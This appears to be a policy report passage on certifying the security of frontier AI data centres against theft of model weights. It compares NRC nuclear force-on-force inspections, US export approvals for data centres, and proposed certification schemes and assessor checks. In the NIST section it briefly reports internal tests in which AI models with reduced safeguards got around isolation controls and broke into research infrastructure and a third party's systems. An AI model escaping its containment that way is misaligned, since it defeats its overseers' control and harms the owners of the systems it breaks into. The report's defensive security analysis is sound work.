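The NRC tests plants with "force-on-force" inspections. It suspended them after September 2001 while it reviewed its security rules and began a redesigned programme in November 2004. A 2005 law requires the inspections at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat as closely as practicable, and the NRC must limit conflicts of interest that could affect the result.

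The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how an inspection worked in 2025:

1. Inspectors toured the plant, studied its defences and rehearsed attacks on a model of the site.
2. They looked for weak points and wrote attack scenarios, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command.
3. A mock attack force tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Electronic gear simulated the gunfire and explosives.
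4. One team of guards fought the attackers while a second team went on protecting the real plant.
5. If the exercise exposed a serious weakness, the operator put temporary protection in place where necessary and then worked on a lasting repair.

In 2025 the NRC carried out 33 exercises in 18 inspections, including one inspection at a fuel factory. It rated 30 exercises effective, two ineffective and one marginal. A marginal rating means that the attackers simulated destroying some but not all of the equipment they needed to destroy. Between 2018 and 2025 the NRC rated eight exercises ineffective, with never more than two in a year.

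These results are better evidence about the industry than about any one plant. A plant that loses one mock attack in ten would still win both exercises in an inspection 81 per cent of the time, and the NRC might not stage another attack there for three years. Operators must also run their own exercises every year, but the figures above cover only the NRC's.

The NRC classed every ineffective exercise as a finding of "very low" security significance. That label is odd even if the operator soon fixed the problem, because the plant had failed to show it could stop the attacker it was supposed to plan for.

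The mock assaults test guards and barriers, but 41 of the 61 findings inspectors made at power plants in 2025 concerned computer security. Almost all the findings were minor. The NRC only began regular cybersecurity inspections in 2022, and it expects the number of findings to fall as operators gain experience.

Critics have long complained that operators know when an exercise is coming. Some notice is unavoidable because inspectors visit beforehand and the plant has to find a second team of guards. The exercise therefore tests how well the guards fight when they are ready, but real attackers could wait until the guards are tired.

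The choice of mock attackers has also created a conflict of interest. When the redesigned programme began in 2004, the nuclear industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply them. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at many of the plants, so its attackers would sometimes test their own colleagues.

### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the NRC decided to hand most of this work to the operators. The table shows the change for power plants.

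| | Until the end of 2025 | 2026 to 2028 | After 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises the NRC runs or inspects in each three-year cycle | Two, run by the NRC | One run by the NRC and one run by the operator under NRC inspection | One, run by the operator while the NRC observes |
| Who writes the scenario | The NRC | In the NRC's exercise, the operator may write it for the NRC's approval | The NRC must produce a plan for the handover by June 2028 |
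| How the NRC describes the outcome | Effective, marginal, ineffective or indeterminate | As weaknesses to learn from and correct | Not yet settled |

The NRC's staff had recommended only part of this. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed a larger role for operators but wanted the NRC to evaluate two exercises on each visit. A single exercise can end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, records that the commissioners kept one NRC-led exercise for the current cycle and decided to end NRC-led exercises after it.

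King's paper gives reasons for the parts the staff did want. Labels such as "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and arguments over scenarios. Pauses and simulations could also distort the result, and operators who help write the scenarios may explore conditions that the NRC hasn't traditionally tested. But King warned that the quality of scenarios could vary and that people might doubt the tests' independence. The NRC would also stop formally judging the outcome, which would end the published series of results.

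Two further changes narrow what the mock attackers may do. The NRC plans to use an industry-developed scoring method that caps how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario can include. It will also stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow passages that cross the security boundary. The disused drainage tunnel under Ashby could be one such passage. Inspectors would still look for these passages on other visits, but the mock attackers would not try to enter through them.

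The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the new inspections will use about half the resources of the old ones and focus on the activities that matter most. Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist at the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he argues that letting plants run their own tests creates a conflict of interest and violates the 2005 law.

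Lyman's objection is strong, because an operator that writes the scenario and supplies the attackers has a strong incentive to avoid testing its worst weakness, and an observer can't easily tell which attacks it left out. The industry had asked for much the same arrangement before September 2001, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. In that period the NRC cancelled its exercises, then reinstated them after dissenting staff went to the press.

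In June 2026 the NRC (2026) also proposed to rewrite the security rules themselves. The design basis threat would remain, but operators would have more freedom in how they meet it:

- The minimum of ten armed responders at each plant would go, and each operator would work out how many it needs.
- An operator could rely partly on local police or other outside forces, or entirely on them with the NRC's approval.
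- Plants would have to prevent a release of radiation above a set dose. The current rule tells them to prevent serious damage to the core and sabotage of spent fuel.
- If an operator showed that the design basis attackers couldn't cause such a release, even with nobody trying to stop them, most of the physical security rules would no longer apply.
- Guards would practise tactical responses twice a year instead of four times.

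The NRC expects the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, to save about $45 million to $52 million a year. Some of the old requirements are clearly outdated, such as a minimum level of lighting, since modern sensors can detect an intruder in the dark. The plan to rely on police is harder to defend. Lyman argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that officers may be busy elsewhere and lack the training to fight terrorists. As of September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the final rule for 12 January 2027.

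The two reforms work against each other. A regulator that stops prescribing the number of guards needs a good test of whether an operator's guards are enough, but the NRC is giving up control of its most realistic test while it gives operators more freedom.

### What an AI regulator could copy

One fixed attacker for all sites, with a separate security plan for each, would suit AI data centres well. The regulator would decide once what Ashby and its competitors must withstand, and each developer would argue that its own walls, networks and staff can withstand it. The NRC notes that operators built the existing reactors without considering security in the initial design. A developer that knew the attacker in advance could avoid that mistake.

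Mock attacks would also work for data centres, in some ways better than they do for power plants. A team of authorised hackers can carry out a real theft, whereas mock attackers at a power plant can't fire real bullets at the guards. Ashby's developer could put a worthless file the size of the model on the servers that hold the weights and pay the team to steal it. Only a few executives would need to know, so the defenders would have no warning. The team could try again every few months, which would give far better evidence than one or two official exercises every three years. It would have to work carefully, since a mistake could crash a training run or expose the real weights.

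Mock attacks are a less convincing test of defences against an intelligence service. An armed assault on a reactor might last minutes or hours, so an exercise can cover all of it. But a spy can work inside a company for years before taking any files, which a month-long test can't reproduce. The regulator would have to judge some defences, such as staff vetting, by other means.

Excluding enemy states makes much less sense for AI data centres than for power plants. The exclusion is tolerable at a power plant partly because a foreign government that attacked one would risk war with the United States, and the armed forces exist to deter such attacks. Spying carries no comparable risk, and capable states do it routinely in peacetime. The military doesn't defend a developer's network against foreign hackers. A government that stole files in peacetime might not even count as an "enemy" under the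 nuclear rule.

If AI developers could exclude attacks by states, a site could be certified while its model weights remained exposed to the attackers most able to steal them. Anthropic's 2024 security standard had a similar gap because it excluded some of these attacks. The nuclear exclusion rests on an official statement that the government will deal with foreign enemies, whereas a company that writes its own exclusion has no such promise.

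Part of the nuclear rule could still apply. It would be unreasonable to make Ashby's developer defend the hall against missiles or a foreign army, and a certificate could exclude those attacks. For espionage, it would be better to divide the work between the developer and the government by task than by attacker. The developer controls the networks, the doors and access to the weights, so it would have to defend them against states. The government could check staff against intelligence records, warn of planned operations and send armed help.

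The certificate would then depend on the government doing its share. Chemical plants lost access to terrorist watchlist checks when the law authorising those checks expired. If the same happened to vetting at Ashby, the certifier would have to reassess the site even though the developer had changed nothing.

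## Export approval for data centres that hold advanced AI chips

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can send inspectors to any nuclear plant in the United States, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has to make decisions about data centres in other countries. Its power over them comes mainly from the American chips their operators want to buy. BIS can review each purchase separately or approve an operator in advance.

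### One purchase at a time

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, largely to stop China from using them for military purposes, and extended the restrictions to more countries a year later. Companies need a licence for any export the restrictions cover. Officials reviewing an application start from a general policy for the destination, then consider the goods, the buyer and the intended use.

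Export licensing policy can change suddenly. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. This improved buyers' chances of approval even if they had not improved their security.

Suppose Ashby's developer builds a second hall abroad, in a country where advanced chips need a licence. If it later wants more chips than its licence covers, it must apply again and may be refused, which could leave the finished building half empty.

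### Approval in advance

BIS already ran a "validated end user" programme for trusted companies in China and India, most of them in the chip industry. In October 2024 it extended the programme to data centres in any country where advanced chips need a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An approved operator can rely on one general authorisation instead of individual licences, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains. It may use the chips only at its own approved sites and needs separate permission to send them to another country.

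The rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), requires an applicant to disclose a great deal:

- its current and potential customers, unless a law forbids this;
- its ties to governments, armed forces and companies on US blacklists;
- the physical and computer security at each site, including who may enter and who may log in;
- its network design and its plans for cybersecurity, monitoring, staff security and incidents;
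- how much computing power each use needs;
- how it will keep Chinese equipment and suppliers out.

According to BIS, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, chaired by Commerce, decides whether to approve the operator. The committee also considers whether the host country's government has promised that the technology will be used safely and securely. An operator with an excellent security plan could therefore be rejected because its host government wouldn't make that promise.

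If the committee agrees, BIS sends a letter listing the permitted goods and any conditions, tailored to the risks of the case. BIS's examples of conditions include requiring security measures, barring people who work for countries of concern, and limiting the computing power sold to those countries. This is site-by-site certification, with no published security level that an operator could build a data centre to meet.

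The committee may ask for a site visit before it decides, and the operator must agree to later visits by US officials. The operator must report twice a year on which chips it has received, how it uses them and who its customers are, and must promptly report any important change. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke all or part of an approval. The sentence in the rule that grants this power lists no grounds for using it.

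In 2024, the public list of approved companies included Samsung's memory chip factory in Xi'an, China, under the older part of the programme. Samsung could import almost anything it needed to develop or make one type of memory chip, except the most advanced lithography equipment. The entry gives outsiders the factory's address and the permitted goods, but no information about guards, networks or staff. BIS revoked the approval in 2025, so even a large company with an established factory couldn't count on keeping its status.

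BIS expected ten applications under the data-centre programme, which would be few enough for the committee to study each one closely. It promised "quick and reliable" exports to approved sites but did not say how long approval would take. Its paperwork estimate of 29.4 minutes per submission covers many kinds of routine forms and is far too short for preparing a data centre's security plans.

### What the approval certifies

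BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) presented high standards of physical security and cybersecurity as a way to protect national security. The programme mainly exists to keep chips and computing power away from the wrong users, but some of the evidence it collects also helps in judging whether a thief could steal model weights.

| Evidence from the operator | Use against diversion of chips | Use against theft of weights |
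|---|---|---|
| Inventory of chips | Reveals missing chips | None, since copying a file removes nothing |
| Customers and their use of computing power | Can reveal a banned company renting chips | Little, unless the thief is a customer |
| Rules for entry and logins | Identify who could remove or misuse chips | Identify who could reach the weights |
| Monitoring plan | Helps detect suspicious workloads | Helps detect theft if it covers outgoing data |
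| Supply chain plan | Keeps banned suppliers out | Reduces the risk of tampered hardware |

The timing of the reports is also better suited to protecting chips than model weights. If someone sold a rack of chips in early January, BIS might not learn of the gap in the inventory until mid-July, but officials could still trace the buyer or block the operator's next order. The July inventory would look normal even if a thief had copied the weights months earlier.

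The larger problem is that the rule, like SOC 2 and ISO 27001, does not specify what kind of attacker a site's security must withstand. BIS's introduction to the rule mentions compliance with "relevant NIST standards", but the binding list at the end requires only a "cybersecurity plan".

The committee could still demand strong defences in its letter, and the Defense Department has people who know what foreign spies can do. An approved site may therefore be very secure, but the approval alone doesn't show that it is.

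### Named standards, briefly

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It imposed a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The rule also split advance approval for data centres into two types. A "universal" approval gave an operator a single authorisation, according to BIS's notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, while a "national" approval applied country by country.

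Both would have required operators to meet the same baseline security obligations, partly borrowed from FedRAMP. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives 15 January 2026 as their effective date. Companies had to comply with most of the rule by mid-May 2025, but BIS allowed a full year for three paragraphs of the requirements for approved operators.

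This would have moved export approval closer to fixed levels. Ashby's developer could have read the requirements before it designed its foreign hall, instead of learning them from a letter. It still wouldn't have known which attacker the requirements were meant to stop, because FedRAMP's tiers depend on the harm a breach would do.

The licence requirement for weights would not have filled this gap. It would have stopped a developer from sending its own model to certain places without permission, but it would not have prevented anyone from stealing the weights.

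BIS announced in May 2025, under President Trump, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and US allies had protested its effects. BIS didn't formally rescind the rule until November 2026. In the 18 months between, according to Morrison Foerster, companies couldn't be sure which parts were still valid, and the date for the security obligations passed.

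The standards disappeared along with a trade policy that many companies and governments disliked for other reasons, so nobody knows whether operators could have met them or whether they would have stopped a capable thief. A government that wants its security levels to last should probably put them in a separate rule, which export officials could refer to but which would stay in force if the export policy were repealed.

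### The rules in late 2026

The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the diffusion framework and took effect on 19 November 2026. It is mostly about who uses the chips.

Chinese companies had been able to rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. In 2009 BIS advised that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated the advice in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in a third country could therefore buy the chips and let a Chinese customer use them remotely.

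Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will supply a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, a tiny part of a frontier training cluster, reach the threshold. BIS adds linked sites together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them.

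Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A site that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, even if its chips arrived years earlier. BIS expects operators to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files certain reports. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries and removes the export category for model weights.

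BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, which lists what a data centre must submit for the 2024 advance approval, was still in the regulations in June 2026.

Suppose Ashby's developer is American and builds its foreign hall in Malaysia, for its own use only. It can import the chips under the exemption and copy its best model there without a licence specifically for weights. No US export official has to check the hall's doors, networks or staff. The exemption makes sense if the worry is that a Malaysian reseller will ship chips to China, but much less sense if the worry is that somebody will steal the model, since a thief may want an American developer's weights more than anything else in the country.

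### When the host is the attacker

Sites abroad face some dangers that Ashby doesn't. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. If an adversary attacked Ashby, US forces and police could respond. At the site in Malaysia, the developer would depend on Malaysian forces, and Malaysia's government might not want to be drawn into someone else's conflict.

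The host government could also be the attacker. Its police could enter the data centre with a warrant, and its courts could order local employees to cooperate and keep quiet about it. Its customs officers could open shipments of replacement parts, and its intelligence service could rent the building next door or tap the cables under the street.

RAND's levels don't allow for this very well. RAND counts legal cover and the ability to intercept communications among an OC4 attacker's resources, but a much weaker intelligence service may have both in its own country. A country that could never run an OC4 operation against Ashby might come close to running one against a data centre in its own capital. Two identical buildings with identical staff rules could therefore deserve different ratings because of where they are.

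A host government has good reasons not to raid a data centre for model weights. It probably wants the investment and the next generation of chips, and other foreign companies would notice a raid. These reasons are weaker in a war or a serious dispute with Washington, when the government might decide that the weights are worth more than the relationship.

The promises that host governments made under the 2024 programme are more useful against smuggling than against spying. A friendly government can order its customs officers to look for chips leaving the country. But a government that intended to copy a model's weights would sign the same promise, and US officials would struggle to detect the breach.

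If they did catch it, revoking the approval would cut off new chips, including replacements for failed ones, so the hall would gradually lose capacity. That is a real penalty for a host that wants a working data centre, but it would not recover the stolen file.

A certifier could deal with part of this by treating the host's intelligence service as a likely attacker at every foreign site. The developer might keep its newest weights at home and send only older models abroad. It could also require one of the two people who must approve access to the weights to live and work in another country. The host could then pressure the approver within its reach, but would still need the other to agree.

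## Proposals for running a certification scheme for frontier developers

For a security level to protect anything, someone must write the detailed rules, inspect the sites, decide which ones pass and punish those that don't. Mitch and colleagues studied how other US industries divide these jobs, then sketched four arrangements for frontier AI. They compared regimes for chemical plants, nuclear power, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, government clouds and defence contractors, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

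Relatively few of these people worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration was taking office. Mitch and colleagues also found too little public data to work out which regime produces the best security. Their study is therefore better evidence about how to make companies follow rules than about whether the rules stop attackers.

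### What a regime needs

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security.

The organisation running the scheme needs legal powers as well as staff. NERC, an industry group that writes security rules for the North American electricity grid, spent years without the power to enforce them, and some companies didn't fully comply. Congress gave it that power in 2005. The US health department could already punish hospitals and insurers that failed to protect patients' records, but its investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while breaches and complaints rose. A shortage of capacity also contributed to FedRAMP's delays and the backlog of chemical plants.

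Companies are poor judges of their own compliance. The health department relied mainly on self-assessments at first. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. In 2019, auditors found that some Pentagon contractors who had vouched for their own security didn't use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Both cases are evidence against the draft SL5 standard's plan to let a company's own security officer approve its site.

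Regulators seldom use their heaviest penalties. They usually give a company a deadline to fix a problem and reserve fines or suspensions for serious, repeated or deliberate failures.

### Ashby under a government mandate

The strictest of the four arrangements would need an act of Congress. It would give regulatory powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models with developers' voluntary cooperation. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee CAISI's major decisions.

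The regulator would sort developers into tiers by training compute, the number of calculations they used to train a model. Mitch and colleagues offer these thresholds as an illustration:

| Tier | Training calculations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | A security plan that covers prescribed controls and defence against states, regular audits, government hacking tests and continuous reporting |
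| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | A security plan that covers prescribed controls, and a yearly audit |
| 3 | Fewer than 10²³ | Registering the model, meeting the prescribed controls and certifying itself |

For scale, 10,000 accelerators that each managed 400 trillion useful calculations a second would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. If Ashby's developer trained a model of that size, it would go through these steps:

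1. The developer registers the model, estimates its training compute and assesses its own security.
2. The regulator places the developer in tier 1.
3. The developer looks for weaknesses in its systems, infrastructure, staff practices and suppliers. It then writes a security plan for the site, which has to deal with the cooling contractor's remote connection.
4. The regulator reviews the plan and visits Ashby. Inspectors interview engineers and executives, follow the training process from start to finish and compare what they see with the plan.
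5. Government hackers, for example from the NSA or CISA, attack the site and report the results to the regulator.
6. After approval, the developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours. It also submits regular scans for software flaws and a quarterly report on lesser incidents and how quickly it detected them.

Employees could report violations to the regulator in confidence, and the law would forbid the company from retaliating. This would help with problems that inspectors rarely see, such as two engineers who approve each other's changes without reading them.

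If an inspector discovered that a manager had restored the contractor's connection without telling anyone, the regulator would order a corrective plan and check progress every month. The developer might have 30 days to fix a critical failure or 90 days for a moderate one. If it did nothing, it could face fines. Mitch and colleagues suggest $100,000 to $500,000 for moderate violations such as late incident reports. For systemic failures, they suggest $10 million plus a daily fine of, for instance, $5 million until the developer fixes them.

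The proposals would cap total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days. A young company with $50 million in revenue would owe at most $1 million, even if investors had given it billions to spend on training. The regulator's power to halt training would threaten such a company much more than any fine.

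Training compute is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how dangerous a model is. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers, or finds a more efficient method, could build a dangerous model below the compute threshold. The regulator would have to either lower the threshold as methods improved or also test what the models can do.

The mandate combines fixed requirements with site-by-site certification. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the prescribed controls could match RAND's SL3. Tier 1 developers would also have to achieve certain results, such as preventing a capable state from copying the weights, but could choose how. These results correspond only to SL3 and SL4, so even a tier 1 site would not have to stop an intelligence service's top-priority operations.

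### Federal contracts, industry certificates and voluntary help

The government could avoid needing a new law by making security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. The White House budget office would issue the policy, and an expanded FedRAMP would run the scheme. Mitch and colleagues note that agencies can already use some frontier models through approved clouds, but the developers haven't applied all the government's controls to the systems where they build the models. The new scheme would cover those systems too.

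The required level would depend on how an agency used the model. A model handling human resources data would need SL1 to SL3, one handling law enforcement data SL4, and one handling secret or top secret material SL5. The developer would hire an accredited assessor and submit a security plan, and FedRAMP would decide whether to authorise it. Developers could avoid these requirements by declining the agency's work.

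Alternatively, developers could set up their own certification body. Its committees would write the standards, accredit auditors, issue certificates and settle disputes. Government representatives would attend but not vote. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the body's decisions. A public register would list certified models. A member that refused to fix its failings could lose its certificate and be named in public.

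The mildest arrangement has no certificates. Government agencies would share intelligence about attackers, help write standards, lend their hackers for tests and help companies vet staff. Mitch and colleagues rate the four arrangements as follows:

| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in keeping the burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government mandate | High | High | Low |
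| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

The ratings are judgements. The mandate has the highest security rating (first column) mainly because it covers every high-risk developer, even though its targets are SL3 and SL4 and the federal scheme sets SL5 for the most sensitive work. Congress could combine the two by requiring SL5 under the mandate for any model that a foreign state would make a top priority.

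The low rating for industry certification is open to dispute. Developers know their systems better than officials do, and they might find controls that are cheap and effective. They might also be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves. But a voluntary body has to keep its members, so it can't easily adopt a rule that several of them dislike. The electricity industry's standards, for example, left out some cybersecurity measures that a leading standards organisation recommended.

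### What NIST has drafted

Both government schemes would draw on technical standards from NIST that don't exist yet. The White House's AI Action Plan called for standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST's July 2026 draft is a step towards them, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Guo and Tomlinson build their analysis on the four zones of a data centre. Besides theft, tampering and shutdown, they warn of some less obvious problems:

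- Accelerators can keep data in memory after a job ends, where the next customer's program might read it.
- Attackers can poison widely used software. In December 2022 they targeted PyTorch, a popular tool for training models, with a malicious add-on called torchtriton.
- Developers who train one model across several data centres expose the links between them to interception.
- Some chips pass factory tests but make occasional arithmetic errors, which can corrupt a model without anyone noticing.
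- AI agents that work inside a company's systems can become insiders themselves.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests in which the company's models ran with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. RAND's attacker categories rank people and organisations by their resources, so they have no obvious place for a model running on the site's own machines. An inspector at Ashby should therefore ask what both the cooling contractor and the model could reach.

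Guo and Tomlinson recommend measures such as human approval for critical actions and hardware that checks software before running it. They don't set pass-or-fail requirements. They mention criminals, industrial spies and state-backed attackers, but don't define attacker levels or say how much money or time a site should expect each to have. The guidance is voluntary for private companies.

The draft also covers only the computing environment. A separate NIST initiative is to cover the perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff. NIST is still developing a framework for the whole data centre. CAISI produced the July draft jointly with NIST's information technology laboratory, and Tomlinson works there. Public comments closed on 25 September 2026.

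The split could leave gaps. Ashby's cooling contractor logs in over a computer network, works for a supplier and adjusts the building's chillers, so the connection falls partly under each document. If the documents don't state which one covers it, each team might leave it to the other. The final framework would also need to specify an attacker to defend against, or it would share SOC 2's main weakness.

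### Other proposals and their legal force

IAPS drew on input from 21 security experts and proposes that NIST write the standard in phases, starting with today's best practice and working up to protection against attacks by states. CAISI, the defence and homeland security departments, the NSA and industry would help. Governments could then require the standard in contracts and export approvals, which would give export officials the published security level they lack. Companies could also use it to show insurers, investors and customers how secure they are.

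Working in phases would produce something useful soon, but the government might stop after the easy phases. DHS left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade. NIST could reduce this risk by publishing, at the start, a description of the attacker that the final phase is meant to defend against. Architects and chip makers could then begin work before the detailed controls were ready.

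IAPS's *After Mythos* also proposes that the NSA extend its partnership with industry to data centres that hold frontier weights. Participation would be voluntary, and the NSA would help these sites detect and analyse threats. A small pilot would test how practical and expensive it is to run models under advanced security. This would be especially useful because nobody has yet tested a complete SL5 site.

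*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scheme modelled on the US rules for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI models, each with its own safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do at major financial institutions.

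Like FedRAMP's tiers, these levels would be based on harm, so the agencies would still have to match each one to a type of attacker, for example by using RAND's security levels.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government should treat frontier developers' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. They address their proposals to the president, who can often act faster than Congress. But a successor can undo the work just as quickly, as happened to the export rule that the Biden administration published in its last days.

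OpenAI has also asked governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, and supports independent assessments. A company that expects to spend heavily on security has good reason to want its competitors to have to do the same.

| Proposal | Who would write the rules | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Government mandate | The new regulator, drawing on NIST's standards | None unless Congress passes a law |
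| Authorisation for federal use | The White House budget office and FedRAMP | None yet, and it would bind only developers who take part |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | None yet, and it would bind only members |
| NIST's July draft | NIST | Voluntary for private companies |
| IAPS's phased standard | NIST, with security agencies and industry | None unless governments put it into contracts, export approvals or law |
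| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | NIST and other federal agencies | None as a proposal |

None of these proposals binds developers today. EU law does require them to provide adequate cybersecurity, but the EU hasn't published what level of attacker they must defend against. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats the administration's framework for AI models as licensing in practice. In October the administration had still not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered or who was allowed to read it, and developers who haven't seen it can't design data centres to meet it.

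Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure and found limited optimism that the measures were feasible. Because the experts answered in early 2025 and considered a much wider range of dangers than stolen weights, their doubts are only weak evidence against certification, but they are a reason to try a scheme on a few sites first.

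### Checking the assessors

A certificate is reliable only if the assessor did the work well, and customers rarely see that work. The payment card industry uses outside scanning services to check whether online shops follow its security rules. Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested these services by building a fake shop and planting 35 flaws in it (*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, 2020).

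Some of the flaws were server misconfigurations and others were programming errors, including one that lets an attacker slip commands into the shop's database. The shop also broke the industry's rules by storing passwords, card numbers and card security codes without encryption. Rahaman and colleagues tried six of the industry's scanning services, costing from about $250 to $2,995 a year. They then tried four general-purpose scanners, two commercial and two free, to see whether these would detect flaws that the industry's services had missed.

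Mitch and colleagues report that some card-industry scanners failed to detect known flaws consistently. As a result, organisations sometimes received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

The experiment shows that a certifier needs to test its assessors, since a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether a scan was careful or careless. Assessors at Ashby might not miss the same share of flaws, however, because an SL3 test is much more thorough than an automated scan of a shop. Some of the planted flaws, such as the way the shop stored passwords, would also be hard for any scanner to detect from outside.

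A scheme for AI sites could copy the method. The certifier would build a small training cluster, plant flaws in it and ask each applicant to assess it before accrediting them. The flaws might include an unmonitored remote connection, a research tool that leaks weights one row at a time and a guard who lets visitors in without checking their names. The certifier would have to change the flaws regularly, or assessors would learn what to look for. Rahaman and colleagues made their shop easy to reconfigure and published its code so others could reuse it.

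### Who pays, and who has the skills

Under the scheme for federal suppliers, the developer chooses its own assessor. That arrangement would suit the frontier AI industry poorly because assessors would have so few customers. If five developers bought equal shares of all the assessments, an assessor that upset one of them would risk losing access to a fifth of the market.

Accreditation helps because an assessor that passes insecure sites could lose its licence. But the certifier would first have to discover the mistakes, which is hard because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. A better answer is for the certifier to collect a fee from every developer and assign the assessors itself, perhaps with a different team each time. Developers may object that a new team needs weeks to learn how a site works. The certifier could keep one experienced member from the last visit and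 replace the rest.

Another problem with an industry body is that employees of the companies under assessment would sit on the committees that accredit auditors and decide on certificates. Its rules could bar members from voting on their own companies, but a handful of competitors would still be judging one another, each knowing that the others would later judge it.

Examiners who work inside a company would see far more than visiting examiners, but they could also come to depend on the people around them. IAPS argues in *Embedded Evaluators for Frontier AI* that whether embedded evaluators provide a real check depends on their contracts. A security examiner's contract should state whether the company can dismiss her, restrict what she sees or stop her from reporting a weakness to the regulator.

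Government teams don't need the developer's business, and they have experience that few private firms can match. One CISA team spent eight months attacking a federal agency as a foreign state would. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two or three months. The longer test is much closer to what an intelligence service would do, but it ties up scarce staff. If 40 frontier training sites each needed an eight-month test every year, the government would need about 27 teams working year-round. It would probably have to keep the long tests for the few sites with the most valuable models and use shorter ones elsewhere.

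### Clearances and secret findings

Some government hackers use classified information to imitate foreign intelligence services more accurately, which makes their tests more realistic but the results harder to share. Most of Ashby's engineers would have no security clearance, so the team might have to tell them that the management network had failed without explaining how.

Mitch and colleagues describe how agencies can share intelligence with AI companies through a "tearline", a version of a classified report that people without clearances may read. This works well for a warning about fake emails, because staff only need to know what to look for. It works less well after a company fails a security test, because engineers can't be sure they have fixed a flaw they don't understand, and the company can't easily challenge the finding. The testers could repeat the attack after the repair, which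 would at least show whether that method still worked. The company could also have a few of its security staff cleared to read the full report.

The public needs some information too. The reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 reached the public through unnamed sources, so outsiders couldn't judge them. Under the mandate, the regulator would publish a yearly summary without identifying developers, though it could name those that broke the rules. The health department already publishes a list of organisations that suffered breaches affecting more than 500 people.

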